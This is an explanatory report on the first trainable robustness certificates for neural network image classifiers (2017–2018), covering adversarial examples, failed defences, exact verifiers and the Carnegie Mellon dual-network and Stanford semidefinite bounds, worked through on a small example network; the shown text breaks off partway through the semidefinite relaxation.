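# The first trainable robustness certificates for neural networks, 2017–2018

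## Adversarial examples, broken defences and what a certificate proves

A robustness certificate for a neural network is a computed proof that no small change to a given input can change the network's answer. By early 2017, verification tools could produce such proofs, but only slowly, for very small networks, and after training had finished. Between November 2017 and July 2018, four research groups, at Carnegie Mellon University, Stanford, DeepMind and ETH Zurich, each published a method that trains the network and the proof together. All four were responding to adversarial examples, a weakness publicly known since 2013.

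In 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly by changing the pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They called such deliberately altered inputs adversarial examples. Random noise is far less effective. On handwritten digits, a network was still right about half the time when noise made the images hardly readable, while much smaller tailored changes brought its accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data.

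Researchers limit such changes with a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), the most that any one input value may change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 lets an attacker shift every pixel at once by up to a tenth of the full range. The allowed inputs form a box around the original image, with one dimension per pixel. If the budget is too large, testing robustness is pointless. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey.

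A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. The margin is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one, so the classifier is wrong when any margin is positive. Training uses a smoother quantity, the loss, which grows as the scores of the wrong classes rise relative to the score of the right one. The worst-case loss at an input is the largest loss anywhere in the box around it.

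*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why tiny changes do so much damage by using the formula for the worst case on a linear classifier, whose scores are weighted sums of the pixels. The attacker raises every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. All the shifts push the score the same way, so it moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 784 pixels, an ε of 0.1 and weights that average 0.05 in size, the score moves by almost 4. A neural network is not linear, but its loss has a slope (a gradient) at each input, and an attacker can treat that slope as constant across the whole box. The resulting attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step that changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten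 digits 28 pixels square, this step with an ε of 0.25 produced images that an ordinary network got wrong 89.4% of the time.

### Two defences and how they failed

Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed a defence against the attack. They trained the network on the original images and their single-step adversarial versions with equal weight, and regenerated the adversarial versions as the network changed. This was the first practical form of adversarial training, and it cut the error on single-step examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

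Defensive distillation followed a year later. The defender trains one network with its output probabilities smoothed, then trains a second network to reproduce those probabilities instead of the original labels. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported that this cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. They attributed the improvement to a reduction, by a factor of 10^30, in the gradients that attackers follow.

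Defensive distillation failed because a vanishing gradient stops an attacker who follows it but leaves the misclassified images in the box. In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner showed this in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They scaled down the inflated scores inside the distilled network, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and got the network to assign 96.4% of MNIST images to a wrong class of their choosing. A month later, their *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced three stronger attacks, each of which found adversarial examples for every image tested on distilled networks.

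Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained how single-step adversarial training failed. A network can lower its loss on single-step examples by becoming robust, or its loss surface can become so sharply curved near each training image that a single gradient step produces only a weak example, even though strong ones remain nearby. They found the second outcome in a large image classifier that two of them, Kurakin and Goodfellow, had trained this way in earlier work with another colleague. Single-step examples computed from the classifier's own gradients gave 26.6% error, while examples computed on a different, undefended network gave 36.3% at the same perturbation budget. An attacker with full access to the model should never do worse than one without it, so the gradients had to be misleading. An attacker could avoid much of this problem by taking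 a small random step before computing the gradient.

In both cases the defenders had measured how well certain attacks worked and treated the result as a measure of robustness. By autumn 2017 this pattern was clear enough that the Carnegie Mellon and Stanford groups both cited the "arms race" between attacks and defences as their reason for wanting proofs. Researchers broke another batch of defences in early 2018.

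### The min-max objective and its weak half

The most durable defence of the period came in June 2017, when Mądry and colleagues wrote down what a robust network ought to minimise. In words, it is the average, over the data, of the worst-case loss:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in the box of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is the defender's. If the objective is close to zero, no perturbation in the box causes a large loss, whatever method the attacker uses.

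The inner maximum is hard to compute because a neural network's loss is a bumpy function of the input, with many separate peaks, and no known efficient method reliably finds the highest. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point in the box and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss, moving any pixel that has left the box back to its edge. They then trained the network on the points this procedure reached. To test the approximation, they restarted it 100,000 times around individual images. The runs ended at many different peaks, but the peaks had very similar heights, with no outliers. This is fairly good evidence that gradient methods will not find a much higher peak, but it does not prove that none exists, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated higher peaks are possible.

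An attack returns one point in the box, and the loss there cannot exceed the maximum over the box, so every attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. One MNIST network trained this way, at a budget of 0.3, had an error of 4.4% under the single-step attack, 6.8% under forty steps of the iterative attack, and 10.7% under a hundred steps with twenty restarts. These figures don't establish how high the error could go under stronger attacks.

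### Exact answers, at hours apiece

By 2017, programs called exact verifiers could prove robustness instead of testing it with attacks. For a given input, an exact verifier either returns an adversarial example within the budget or proves that none exists. The best known, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), was built at Stanford for networks of ReLU units. A ReLU is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Once the case is fixed for every unit, the network becomes linear and standard linear-programming methods can settle the question, but n units have up to 2^n combinations of cases. Reluplex delays choosing between the cases for as long as it can, which avoids most of the combinations in practice. The underlying problem is still NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network.

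Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs and five inputs. Individual robustness queries took from a second to about four hours. Checking broader properties of a single network took between 5 and 50 hours when Reluplex finished, and it ran out of time on one property.

Images are harder for Reluplex. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used it to search for the closest possible adversarial example on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units (the intermediate values between the input and the scores). According to the 2018 revision of the paper, the search finished in 38 of 90 cases on the ordinary network. Those cases allowed a rare comparison between the best attack and the true minimum distance. The attack was usually close, within about 12% on average,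 but in many cases the true minimum was 30 or 40% smaller than anything the attack had found. The experiment also showed that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues produced real robustness, at least on a toy network, though nobody could check this on a network of useful size. In the 35 cases that the solver completed for both an ordinary network and one trained by their method, the average distance to the nearest adversarial example rose from 0.039 to 0.165 with the training, although it fell in 7 of them.

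Such a tool also could not be used for training, which requires recomputing the worst-case loss for every training image as the weights change. MNIST has 60,000 training images. At one hour each, a single pass would take nearly seven years on one machine, and training normally takes many passes. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in the Stanford paper *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, and Wong and Kolter (2018), in the Carnegie Mellon paper *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, both rule out exact solvers for training because of the computation required.

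### Minimising an upper bound

The four groups replaced the exact maximum with an upper bound, a quantity provably at least as large as the worst-case loss or margin. Each group's bound is fast enough to compute at every training step and is differentiable, meaning that the computer can work out how a small change in each weight would raise or lower it. Ordinary gradient-based training can then reduce the bound. An image has a certificate once the bound on every wrong class's margin is below zero. This approach is called certified training, and the methods differ mainly in how they derive the bound.

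Raghunathan and colleagues give a good reason for training on an upper bound on the worst-case loss rather than a lower bound. Any approximation is tighter for some networks than for others, and training favours networks for which the objective is low. A lower bound can be low because the attack performs badly, so training may drift towards networks that merely defeat the attack. Tramèr and colleagues had found this happening in single-step training. A loose upper bound is high, so training moves away from networks where the bound is loose. The drawback is that some of these networks are robust but hard to bound, and some of those may be more accurate.

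From here on, this report distinguishes three error rates. The attack error is the share of test images that a particular attack gets the network to misclassify. The true worst-case error is the share that some perturbation within the budget could get it to misclassify, whether or not anyone has found that perturbation. The certified error is the share that the network misclassifies without any perturbation or that lack a certificate. The true worst-case error is at least the attack error and at most the certified error. Suppose an attack fools a network on 11 images out of 100, and the network classifies 70 correctly with a certificate for each. The true worst-case error is then between 11% and 30%. Each of the remaining 19 images may be vulnerable to a better attack, or may be safe even though the method couldn't prove it.

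A certificate covers one input, one budget and one kind of change. It doesn't cover rotation, which can change many pixels by far more than ε while leaving the image looking much the same to a person. Carlini and Wagner measured distance in three ways and remarked that none perfectly matches human judgements of similarity. The four groups accepted the box as the set of allowed changes and worked on what they could prove within it.

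### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network, which appears in none of the four papers, is small enough to bound by hand using each method.

It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

The margin is S − 2.7, where S = h1 + h2. The input to certify is (0, 0) and the budget is 1, so each coordinate may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The coordinates can be negative because they are plain numbers, not pixels. At (0, 0), S is 0 and the margin is −2.7, so the classifier is right.

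How large can S get in the box? Each hidden unit is a convex function of the inputs (it bends upwards and never downwards), and so is their sum. A convex function on a box always reaches its maximum at a corner, which leaves four points to check:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

S is at most 2, so the margin is at most −0.7 and the network is robust at this input. The shortcut works only because both hidden units enter the margin with a positive sign. In a real network some would enter with a negative sign, so the highest point could lie anywhere. Even if it were always at a corner, 784 inputs would give 2^784 corners to check.

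A gradient attack can fail even here. At (0, 0) both units are exactly at their kink, where software usually sets the slope to zero, so the single-step attack does not move and returns S = 0. A random start helps, but in the quarter of the box where x1 is below −|x2|, both units are off and the gradient is again zero, so an attack that starts there also returns 0. From almost anywhere else it climbs to 2. If the threshold were 1.5 instead of 2.7, the network would be vulnerable, but an attacker who got 0 would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

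An upper bound on S can be too high. Each hidden unit can reach 2, but they do so at different corners, and a method that ignores this will overestimate S. Each of the four methods can still certify the input if its bound is between 2 and 2.7. If the bound is above 2.7, the method has to withhold the certificate even though the network is robust.

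## Carnegie Mellon: a linear program bounded by a backward pass

Eric Wong and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon built their upper bound in two steps. They first turned the attacker's problem into a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are linear. Standard software solves such problems reliably, but too slowly to use on every training image. So they bounded the linear program with a calculation that resembles backpropagation, the backward sweep through the layers that training software uses to compute gradients. Both steps can loosen the bound, and Wong and Kolter relied on training to find weights for which it stays tight.

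### A convex set around everything the attacker can reach

Each allowed perturbation of an image produces a list of class scores, and Wong and Kolter call the set of these lists the adversarial polytope. A correctly classified image is safe if the right class has the highest score everywhere in this set. Each ReLU bends the set, and after a few layers its shape is too irregular to search efficiently. They therefore enclose it in a larger set that is convex, meaning that it has no dents, and search that instead. If the right class scores highest throughout the larger set, the image is safe. If another class scores higher somewhere, the image may still be safe, because that point may be one that no allowed perturbation produces.

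They build the larger set one ReLU at a time. Let ẑ be the value that enters a hidden unit and z the value that leaves it, and suppose that ẑ stays between a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u whatever the attacker does. These limits are the unit's pre-activation bounds. If ℓ is at least zero, the unit is always on and z = ẑ. If u is at most zero, it is always off and z = 0. Neither case needs an approximation. When ℓ is negative and u is positive, the unit is undecided, and three inequalities replace the equation z = max(0, ẑ):

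z ≥ 0

z ≥ ẑ

z ≤ u(ẑ − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

The third line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from (ℓ, 0) to (u, u). The three lines enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region containing the graph between ℓ and u. Researchers call this the triangle relaxation.

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, May 2017) had already used the triangle's three inequalities in Planet, an exact verifier. Like Reluplex, Planet searches through combinations of cases for the ReLUs, but it uses triangles for the units whose case it has not yet fixed. If this relaxed problem has no solution, Planet can discard every combination that extends the current one. On an MNIST network with 1,341 nodes, Planet took under two minutes to prove that changing pixels away from the image's border by up to 8% each could not turn a particular 3 into a 4. With a limit of 12%, it had not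 finished after four hours.

Wong and Kolter credit Ehlers with the relaxation. They dropped the search and kept the triangles, which gives up exactness for speed.

Replacing each undecided ReLU with a triangle turns the attacker's problem into a linear program. It minimizes the right class's score minus a wrong class's score, with the input confined to the box, each layer's linear step computed from its weights, and each undecided unit confined to its triangle. The image is certified if the minimum is positive for every wrong class.

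In the small network from the previous section, each hidden unit receives the sum or the difference of two numbers between −1 and 1, so ℓ = −2 and u = 2. The slope of the upper line is 2/4, or 1/2, and the line gives:

h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1

h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1

Adding the two gives S ≤ x1 + 2, and x1 is at most 1, so S is at most 3. The true maximum is 2. At the input (1, 0), both hidden units equal 1, but each triangle allows 1.5, so the total can reach 3. The bound on the margin is therefore 3 − 2.7 = 0.3, which is above zero, so the method gives no certificate.

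### The dual network

A single pass over the MNIST training set would require solving 540,000 linear programs, one for each of the nine wrong classes of every image, and each with thousands of variables. Wong and Kolter avoid solving any of them by using the dual.

The dual of a linear program systematizes the hand calculation above, which multiplied each inequality by a suitable number (here 1) and added the results so that most variables cancelled, leaving a bound. The multipliers are the dual variables. Any multipliers that satisfy the dual's constraints give a valid bound, and the best ones give the exact optimum of the linear program. A method that finds reasonable multipliers with little computation is therefore enough for a proof.

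Wong and Kolter's main result is that such multipliers come from a backward pass through a slightly altered copy of the network. Number the layers from 1 (the input) to k (the scores), and let Wᵢ and bᵢ be the weights and biases that lead from layer i to layer i + 1. Let c be a list with 1 for the right class, −1 for the wrong class under test and 0 elsewhere, so that it picks out the right score minus the wrong one. This is the margin with its sign reversed. The pass starts at the scores and works back:

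νₖ = −c

ν̂ᵢ = Wᵢᵀ νᵢ₊₁

Between these multiplications, each hidden unit turns its incoming signal ν̂ into an outgoing signal ν:

- If the unit is always off, ν = 0.
- If it is always on, ν = ν̂.
- If it is undecided, ν = (u/(u − ℓ)) · max(0, ν̂) − α · max(0, −ν̂), where α is any number from 0 to 1.

The bound then combines the signals:

J = −(ν₂·b₁ + … + νₖ·bₖ₋₁) − x·ν̂₁ − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ + Σ ℓ · max(0, ν)

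The final sum runs over all undecided units, and ‖ν̂₁‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in ν̂₁. J is at most the minimum of the right score minus the wrong score over the box, so −J is an upper bound on the margin.

Like ordinary backpropagation, this backward pass multiplies by the transposed weights, blocks the signal at units that are off and lets it through at units that are on. It differs only at undecided units, where it lets part of the signal through. The term with ε has the same form as the worst case for a linear classifier from Goodfellow and colleagues, which is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, but here the weights are those that the whole network effectively places on each pixel. The last term is negative, since ℓ is negative, and it accounts for the height of the triangles' upper edges above the origin. If no unit is undecided, this term vanishes and the bound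 is exact.

When the signal at a unit is positive, the attacker gains by raising the unit's output, and the upper edge of the triangle limits how far. When the signal is negative, the attacker gains by lowering the output, and the limit comes from the two lower edges, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ ẑ. The bound combines these into z ≥ αẑ, which holds for any α between 0 and 1. The best α for each unit depends on the image and the wrong class, and finding it would take an optimiser.

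Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u − ℓ). The bound is valid because every α in the range is allowed, and fixing α means the method needs no solver. Positive and negative signals now shrink by the same factor, so an undecided unit multiplies its signal by a constant, and the whole backward pass is linear. In an appendix, they derive the dual a second way and find that this is the largest α that does not add to the unit's own contribution to the bound.

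On the small network the pass takes a few lines of arithmetic. Treat the right score minus the wrong one as a single output, 2.7 − h1 − h2, so that c = 1 and the signal starts at −1. Both hidden units have weight −1 in this output, so each receives a signal of 1. Both are undecided with u/(u − ℓ) = 1/2, so each passes on 1/2. The input x1 enters both units with weight 1 and collects 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The input x2 enters with weights 1 and −1 and collects 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. The image term is zero because the input is (0, 0), and the hidden units have no biases. That leaves:

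J = 2.7 − 1 × (1 + 0) + (−2) × 1/2 + (−2) × 1/2 = −0.3

The margin is therefore at most 0.3 and S at most 3, as before. The backward pass matches the linear program here because every signal at the hidden units is positive, so α is never used.

### Limits for every hidden unit, and the loss

Computing the bound requires knowing ℓ and u. In the first hidden layer, each unit's input is linear in the pixels, so the formula for a linear classifier gives both limits exactly. For a deeper unit, Wong and Kolter treat the input as the output of a shorter network ending at that unit and apply the same bound, computing J with c = 1 for the lower limit and c = −1 for the upper. Each layer's limits depend on those of the layers before it, so the algorithm works from front to back. Because the backward pass is linear, the algorithm can extend its stored results one layer at a time without starting again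 for every unit.

The fixed α can also do harm here. Suppose that S fed into another ReLU. The upper limit on S would be 3. For the lower limit, the signals at h1 and h2 are both negative, and α = 1/2 gives a bound of −1, while α = 0 would give 0, the true minimum. With the looser bound, the method would treat the new ReLU as undecided and give it an unnecessary triangle, even though its input is never negative.

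Even so, these limits are far better than those from carrying an independent interval for each unit through the network. Wong and Kolter tried both on a random network with four hidden layers of 100 units. One of its outputs could vary only between 1.81 and 1.85. The convex bound was close to this range, whereas the independent intervals gave −11.68 to 13.47. They concluded that such intervals were of no particular use for robust classification, but their research group, Locus Lab, later wrote in a blog post that interval bounds could be competitive with the best methods if implemented carefully.

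To train a network, Wong and Kolter compute −J for every wrong class and put these numbers into the usual loss function in place of the scores. They call the result the robust loss and prove that it is at least as large as the worst-case loss in the box. The proof requires a loss that stays the same when every score rises by the same amount, as cross-entropy, the standard choice for classification, does. The robust loss assumes that the attacker can push every wrong class to its limit at once, even if different classes need different perturbations. This makes it a looser bound but does not affect the certificates, since a certificate checks the wrong classes one at a time. Every step is differentiable, including the computation of ℓ and u.

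Locus Lab's post shows the effect of training with the bound on a small example. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units was trained in the ordinary way until it correctly classified twelve points in the plane. The full linear program certified 8 of the 12. Three of the other four were vulnerable, since the boundary between the classes ran through their boxes. The fourth was visibly safe, but the relaxation was too loose to prove it. When a network of the same design was trained with the dual bound, which is looser still, all twelve points had certificates. According to Locus Lab, the relaxation is far too loose to be useful on ordinary networks trained on real data.

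The certificate also works without the correct label, so it can be applied to new images once a classifier is in use. If the network's answer provably stays the same throughout the box around a new image, that image cannot be a perturbed version of one the network would have classified differently. A system that flags every image for which this proof fails will catch every adversarial example within the budget, but it will also flag some images that are not adversarial.

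### Results and cost

The MNIST network has two convolutional layers, which apply 16 and 32 small filters across the image, followed by a fully connected layer of 100 units. It has 4,804 hidden units, compared with fewer than 100 in the network on which Carlini and colleagues ran Reluplex. Wong and Kolter used the same design for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing in the same format as the digits) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). For human activity recognition from smartphone sensors, they used a single fully connected layer of 500 units. The attack in the table is the iterative one from Mądry and colleagues.

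| Task | ε | Clean error, ordinary training | Attack error, ordinary training | Clean error, robust training | Attack error, robust training | Certified error, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.07% | 81.68% | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 9.36% | 81.85% | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Activity recognition | 0.05 | 4.95% | 63.82% | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
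| SVHN | 0.01 | 16.01% | 83.43% | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

On MNIST the true worst-case error lies between 4.11% and 5.82%. The narrow range is due to training, since the same bound gave a certified error of 100% on all three image tasks when applied to ordinarily trained networks. For SVHN, Wong and Kolter's table lists a certified error of 40.67% and an attack error of 33.74%, but their text gives 42.09% and 34.52%. They don't explain the difference, which has little effect on the result.

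Robust training raised the clean error by less than one percentage point on MNIST but more than doubled it on Fashion-MNIST. On SVHN, the certified error was still around 40%, even though each pixel could change by only a tenth as much as on MNIST.

Wong and Kolter solved the linear program exactly for the robustly trained MNIST network and found that the backward pass gave almost the same bound. The gap was larger on random and ordinarily trained networks. Robust training had made the network easier to bound partly by shutting much of it down. Few units were undecided, about 90% of those in the last hidden layer were always off, and some convolutional filters had shrunk to zero.

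A tight bound is of little use if the network has become useless, as the activity-recognition task shows. Wong and Kolter retrained that network with larger and larger budgets. At a budget of 0.25, the single-step attack caused 64.24% error and the certified error was 64.47%. At a budget of 1, the clean, attack and certified errors were all 81.80%, as one would expect if the network gave every input the same answer, since no perturbation could change it.

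Training the MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics card for 100 passes over the data. Wong and Kolter estimated that this was between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. With some random starting weights, the network also failed to train at a budget of 0.1. Starting at 0.05 and raising the budget gradually over the first 50 passes fixed this in every case they saw.

The heavy computation comes from two terms in J. The first is the attacker's gain, which is ε times a sum of absolute values. The algorithm can take the absolute value of a pixel's coefficient only after adding up its contributions along every path through the network. In the small example, x2 contributed 1/2 along one path and −1/2 along the other, so taking absolute values first would have given 1 instead of 0. To find the limits for a whole layer of hidden units, the algorithm therefore passes a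 separate vector through the network for each input dimension, or 784 vectors for every MNIST image. The second term, the correction for undecided units, contains max(0, ν), which has the same problem, so each undecided unit adds another vector. The biases take less computation because one vector can carry the total for a layer.

A bigger network tends to have more undecided units, and pushing each vector through it takes more computation, so in the worst case the computation grows with the square of the number of hidden units. For ImageNet, the photograph collection that is the main benchmark for image classifiers, the input alone is too large for the method. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 150,000 input values. Wong and Kolter called using the method at this scale "completely infeasible" and suggested random projections as one way around the problem.

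### Scaling up with random projections

Six months later they had made that idea work in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018), a collaboration between Carnegie Mellon and the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence. Their method estimates the computationally intensive sums from a few random vectors instead of computing every coefficient.

The estimate relies on a property of the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. If each pixel's coefficient is multiplied by a separate random draw from a standard Cauchy distribution, the total of the products also follows a Cauchy distribution, scaled by the sum of the absolute coefficients. Half of all draws from a standard Cauchy distribution fall between −1 and 1, so the median absolute value of the total equals that sum, which is the quantity required for the bound. An average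 would not work, because extreme values are so common that the distribution has no mean. Since the dual network is linear, passing one random vector through it gives one such total, and the median absolute value of a few dozen totals is a fair estimate of the sum. The same method works for the undecided units, because max(0, ν) equals half the sum of |ν| and ν. The random vectors estimate the |ν| part, and a single ordinary vector gives the ν part.

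For a fixed number of random vectors, the computation required grows only linearly with the size of the network. On the MNIST network from the first paper, training with ten random vectors closely matched exact training, and a pass over the data took less than a minute on one graphics card. On a single convolutional layer, the exact computation ran out of memory at roughly 50,000 hidden units, while the projected computation handled 4.2 million in about a second.

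A NIPS reviewer of *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) objected to calling the defence provable, because an estimate of a bound will with some probability fall on the wrong side of the true bound. The reviewer proposed the title "Scaling adversarial defenses with statistical guarantees". Wong and colleagues replied that they need estimates only in training. At test time they no longer have to store gradients, so they can compute the bound exactly. The reviewer accepted this about testing but still wanted the final version to stress that the guarantee was probabilistic.

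Wong and colleagues have the stronger argument as long as someone computes the exact bound. Random vectors in training affect only the resulting weights, and an exact bound on the finished network is a proof however its weights arose. The objection holds for networks too large for even one exact computation per test image. For those, they offer a different estimator with a stated chance of failure. Their example for the MNIST network uses ten sets of 200 random vectors and raises the estimates by about 28% to reach 99% confidence. That is more vectors than an MNIST image has pixels, so the approach makes sense only for much larger inputs. They describe the test errors in their tables as upper bounds but do not state outright which computation produced them.

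The same paper extends the method to more kinds of network. The original derivation applied only to networks in which each layer feeds only the next, but many modern image classifiers have skip connections, which carry values past one or more layers. Wong and colleagues work out a dual rule for each type of operation, and software can then assemble the dual of a whole network from these rules, much as it assembles gradients. A skip connection appears in the dual network as a skip connection running the other way. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the values inside a network during training, helped training converge but loosened the bound, because it centres the values near zero, where more units are undecided.

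### Cascades and what they certify

The third change, a cascade of networks, addresses the shut-down filters. The term with ε in J works like a penalty on the weights, and Wong and colleagues found that it left much of the capacity of even large networks unused. In the cascade, they train one network, remove the training images they can certify with it, train a second network on the rest, and so on. To classify a new image, they go through the networks in order and use the first prediction they can certify.

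The paper's main results, both obtained with cascades, were certified errors of 3.13% on MNIST at a budget of 0.1 and 36.41% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) at a budget of 2/255. The best earlier certified error on CIFAR-10 at this budget was 80%, from the DeepMind group.

| Task | ε | Network | Clean error, single | Certified error, single | Clean error, cascade | Reported certified error, cascade |
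|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | small | 1.37% | 4.99% | 3.13% | 3.13% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | large | 1.08% | 3.67% | 3.18% | 3.42% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | small | 14.87% | 43.10% | 33.64% | 33.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | residual | 31.72% | 46.11% | 35.93% | 36.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | residual | 71.33% | 78.22% | 70.77% | 70.95% |

The cascade's error figures, 3.13% and 36.41%, are not strictly upper bounds on its worst-case error. A certificate from one network proves that this network's answer is constant in the box, but the attacker can also change which network gives the answer. Suppose the first network wrongly labels a picture of a cat as a dog, without a certificate, and the second correctly certifies it as a cat. The cascade answers "cat" and counts the image as certified. The attacker then moves the image slightly, within the budget and away from the first network's decision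 boundary, to a point where that network can certify "dog". The cascade now answers "dog". The paper's prediction rule does not exclude this. The single-network figures, 3.67% and 46.11%, do not have this problem and are the figures to rely on.

Those are still large improvements, though the new techniques do not account for all of the improvement on MNIST. The small MNIST network has the same design as in the first paper, but its certified error fell from 5.82% to 4.48% when Wong and colleagues trained it with the exact bound, without projections. The most likely reason is the revised training schedule. With 50 random vectors, the same network reached 4.99%, so the projections raised the certified error by about half a percentage point.

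Larger networks had lower certified error at small perturbation budgets, but often not at larger ones. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the certified error was 52.75% for the small network and 46.11% for the residual network, which has skip connections and more than 107,000 hidden units. A large network without skip connections did almost as well, at 46.59%. At 8/255, however, that large network had a certified error of 83.43%, against 79.25% for the small one, and the large network also did worse than the small one on MNIST at 0.3. At 8/255, the usual budget in attack research on CIFAR-10, the best single network misclassified 71.33% of the test images before any attack, whereas the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which had no certificates, had an error of 53% under the strongest attacks then known.

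## Stanford: a semidefinite bound on the gradient

Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang of Stanford bounded the margin by bounding its slope. An attacker can move each pixel by at most ε, so if the slope stays below some limit throughout the box, the margin can rise by at most ε times that limit. Their method needs neither pre-activation bounds nor a separate calculation for each image, but it works only for networks with one hidden layer.

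### From the slope to a quadratic program

For a linear classifier this reasoning is exact, because the slope is the same everywhere. For a neural network, the slope at the input, which the fast gradient sign method uses, proves nothing, because the slope may be much steeper a short distance away. Raghunathan and colleagues instead add up the slope along the straight line from the original image to the attacked one. The total is exactly the change in the margin, and the line never leaves the box, so the steepest slope anywhere in the box gives a true upper bound:

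f(x + δ) ≤ f(x) + ε · max over x′ in the box of ‖∇f(x′)‖₁

Here f is the margin, and ‖∇f‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in its gradient.

Finding this maximum is intractable in general, but with one hidden layer the gradient has a simple form. Let W hold the weights from the pixels to the hidden units. Let v hold, for each hidden unit, its weight in the wrong class's score minus its weight in the right class's. Then:

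∇f = Wᵀ diag(v) s

The list s holds the slope of each hidden unit's activation function, and diag(v) is the matrix with v on its diagonal. For a ReLU the slope is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. Exact verifiers are slow because they have to work out which combinations of on and off occur in the box. Raghunathan and colleagues avoid this by letting every entry of s take any value from 0 to 1, independently of the other entries and of the input. Some of these combinations match no real input, which can loosen the bound but cannot invalidate it. The same step works for a sigmoid, a smooth activation function whose slope never exceeds 1/4, which makes the added term four times smaller.

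The absolute values remain. The absolute value of a number is the most one can get by multiplying it by some t between −1 and 1, so one such variable per pixel replaces them:

f(x + δ) ≤ f(x) + ε · max over s and t of tᵀ Wᵀ diag(v) s

This is a quadratic program, because every term multiplies one t by one s. It is not convex. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that it resembles MAXCUT, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. If each node gets the number 1 or −1 according to its group, the number of links between the groups is a quadratic function of these numbers. MAXCUT is NP-hard, but in 1995 Goemans and Williamson found a relaxation that approximates it well and that a computer can solve efficiently, which the Stanford group adapted.

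On the small network from the first section, the quadratic program gives the exact answer. The gradient of S is (s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂). The absolute values of its entries add up to twice the larger of s₁ and s₂, which is at most 2. S is 0 at the input and the budget is 1, so S is at most 2 in the box.

### From numbers to vectors

Goemans and Williamson replaced each unknown number with a vector, and each product of two numbers with the inner product of two vectors. Ordinary numbers are the special case in which all the vectors lie on one line, so the new maximum is at least as large as the old one. The inner products of any list of vectors form a positive semidefinite matrix, and the set of such matrices is convex. Maximising a linear function over this set, subject to linear constraints, is a semidefinite program, which standard solvers handle reliably, though slowly when the matrix is large.

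Raghunathan and colleagues first rescale s so its entries also run from −1 to 1. They then put the constant 1, the t variables and the s variables into a single list, which has D = d + m + 1 entries for d pixels and m hidden units. The quantity to maximise is a quarter of the sum of all products of two entries, with each product weighted by the matching entry of a matrix M built from W and v. In the relaxation, every entry of the list becomes a vector of length at most 1.

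For the small network, after rescaling, the most that S can rise is the maximum of:

t₁ + ½(s₁t₁ + s₁t₂ + s₂t₁ − s₂t₂)

With numbers, the bracket is at most 2, because it equals s₁(t₁ + t₂) + s₂(t₁ − t₂). When each t is 1 or −1, one of the expressions in parentheses is 0 and the other is 2 or −2.

Unit vectors can give a larger total. Let e be the unit vector that stands for the constant 1, so that the first term becomes e·t₁. Let t₁ point along e and t₂ be perpendicular to it, with s₁ halfway between t₁ and t₂, and s₂ halfway between t₁ and −t₂. Each of the four terms in the bracket then contributes cos 45° ≈ 0.707, so the bracket comes to 2√2 and the total to 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

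No arrangement gives a larger value. The bracket is at most the length of t₁ + t₂ plus the length of t₁ − t₂. The squares of these two lengths add up to at most 4, so the lengths themselves add up to at most 2√2, reached when both equal √2.

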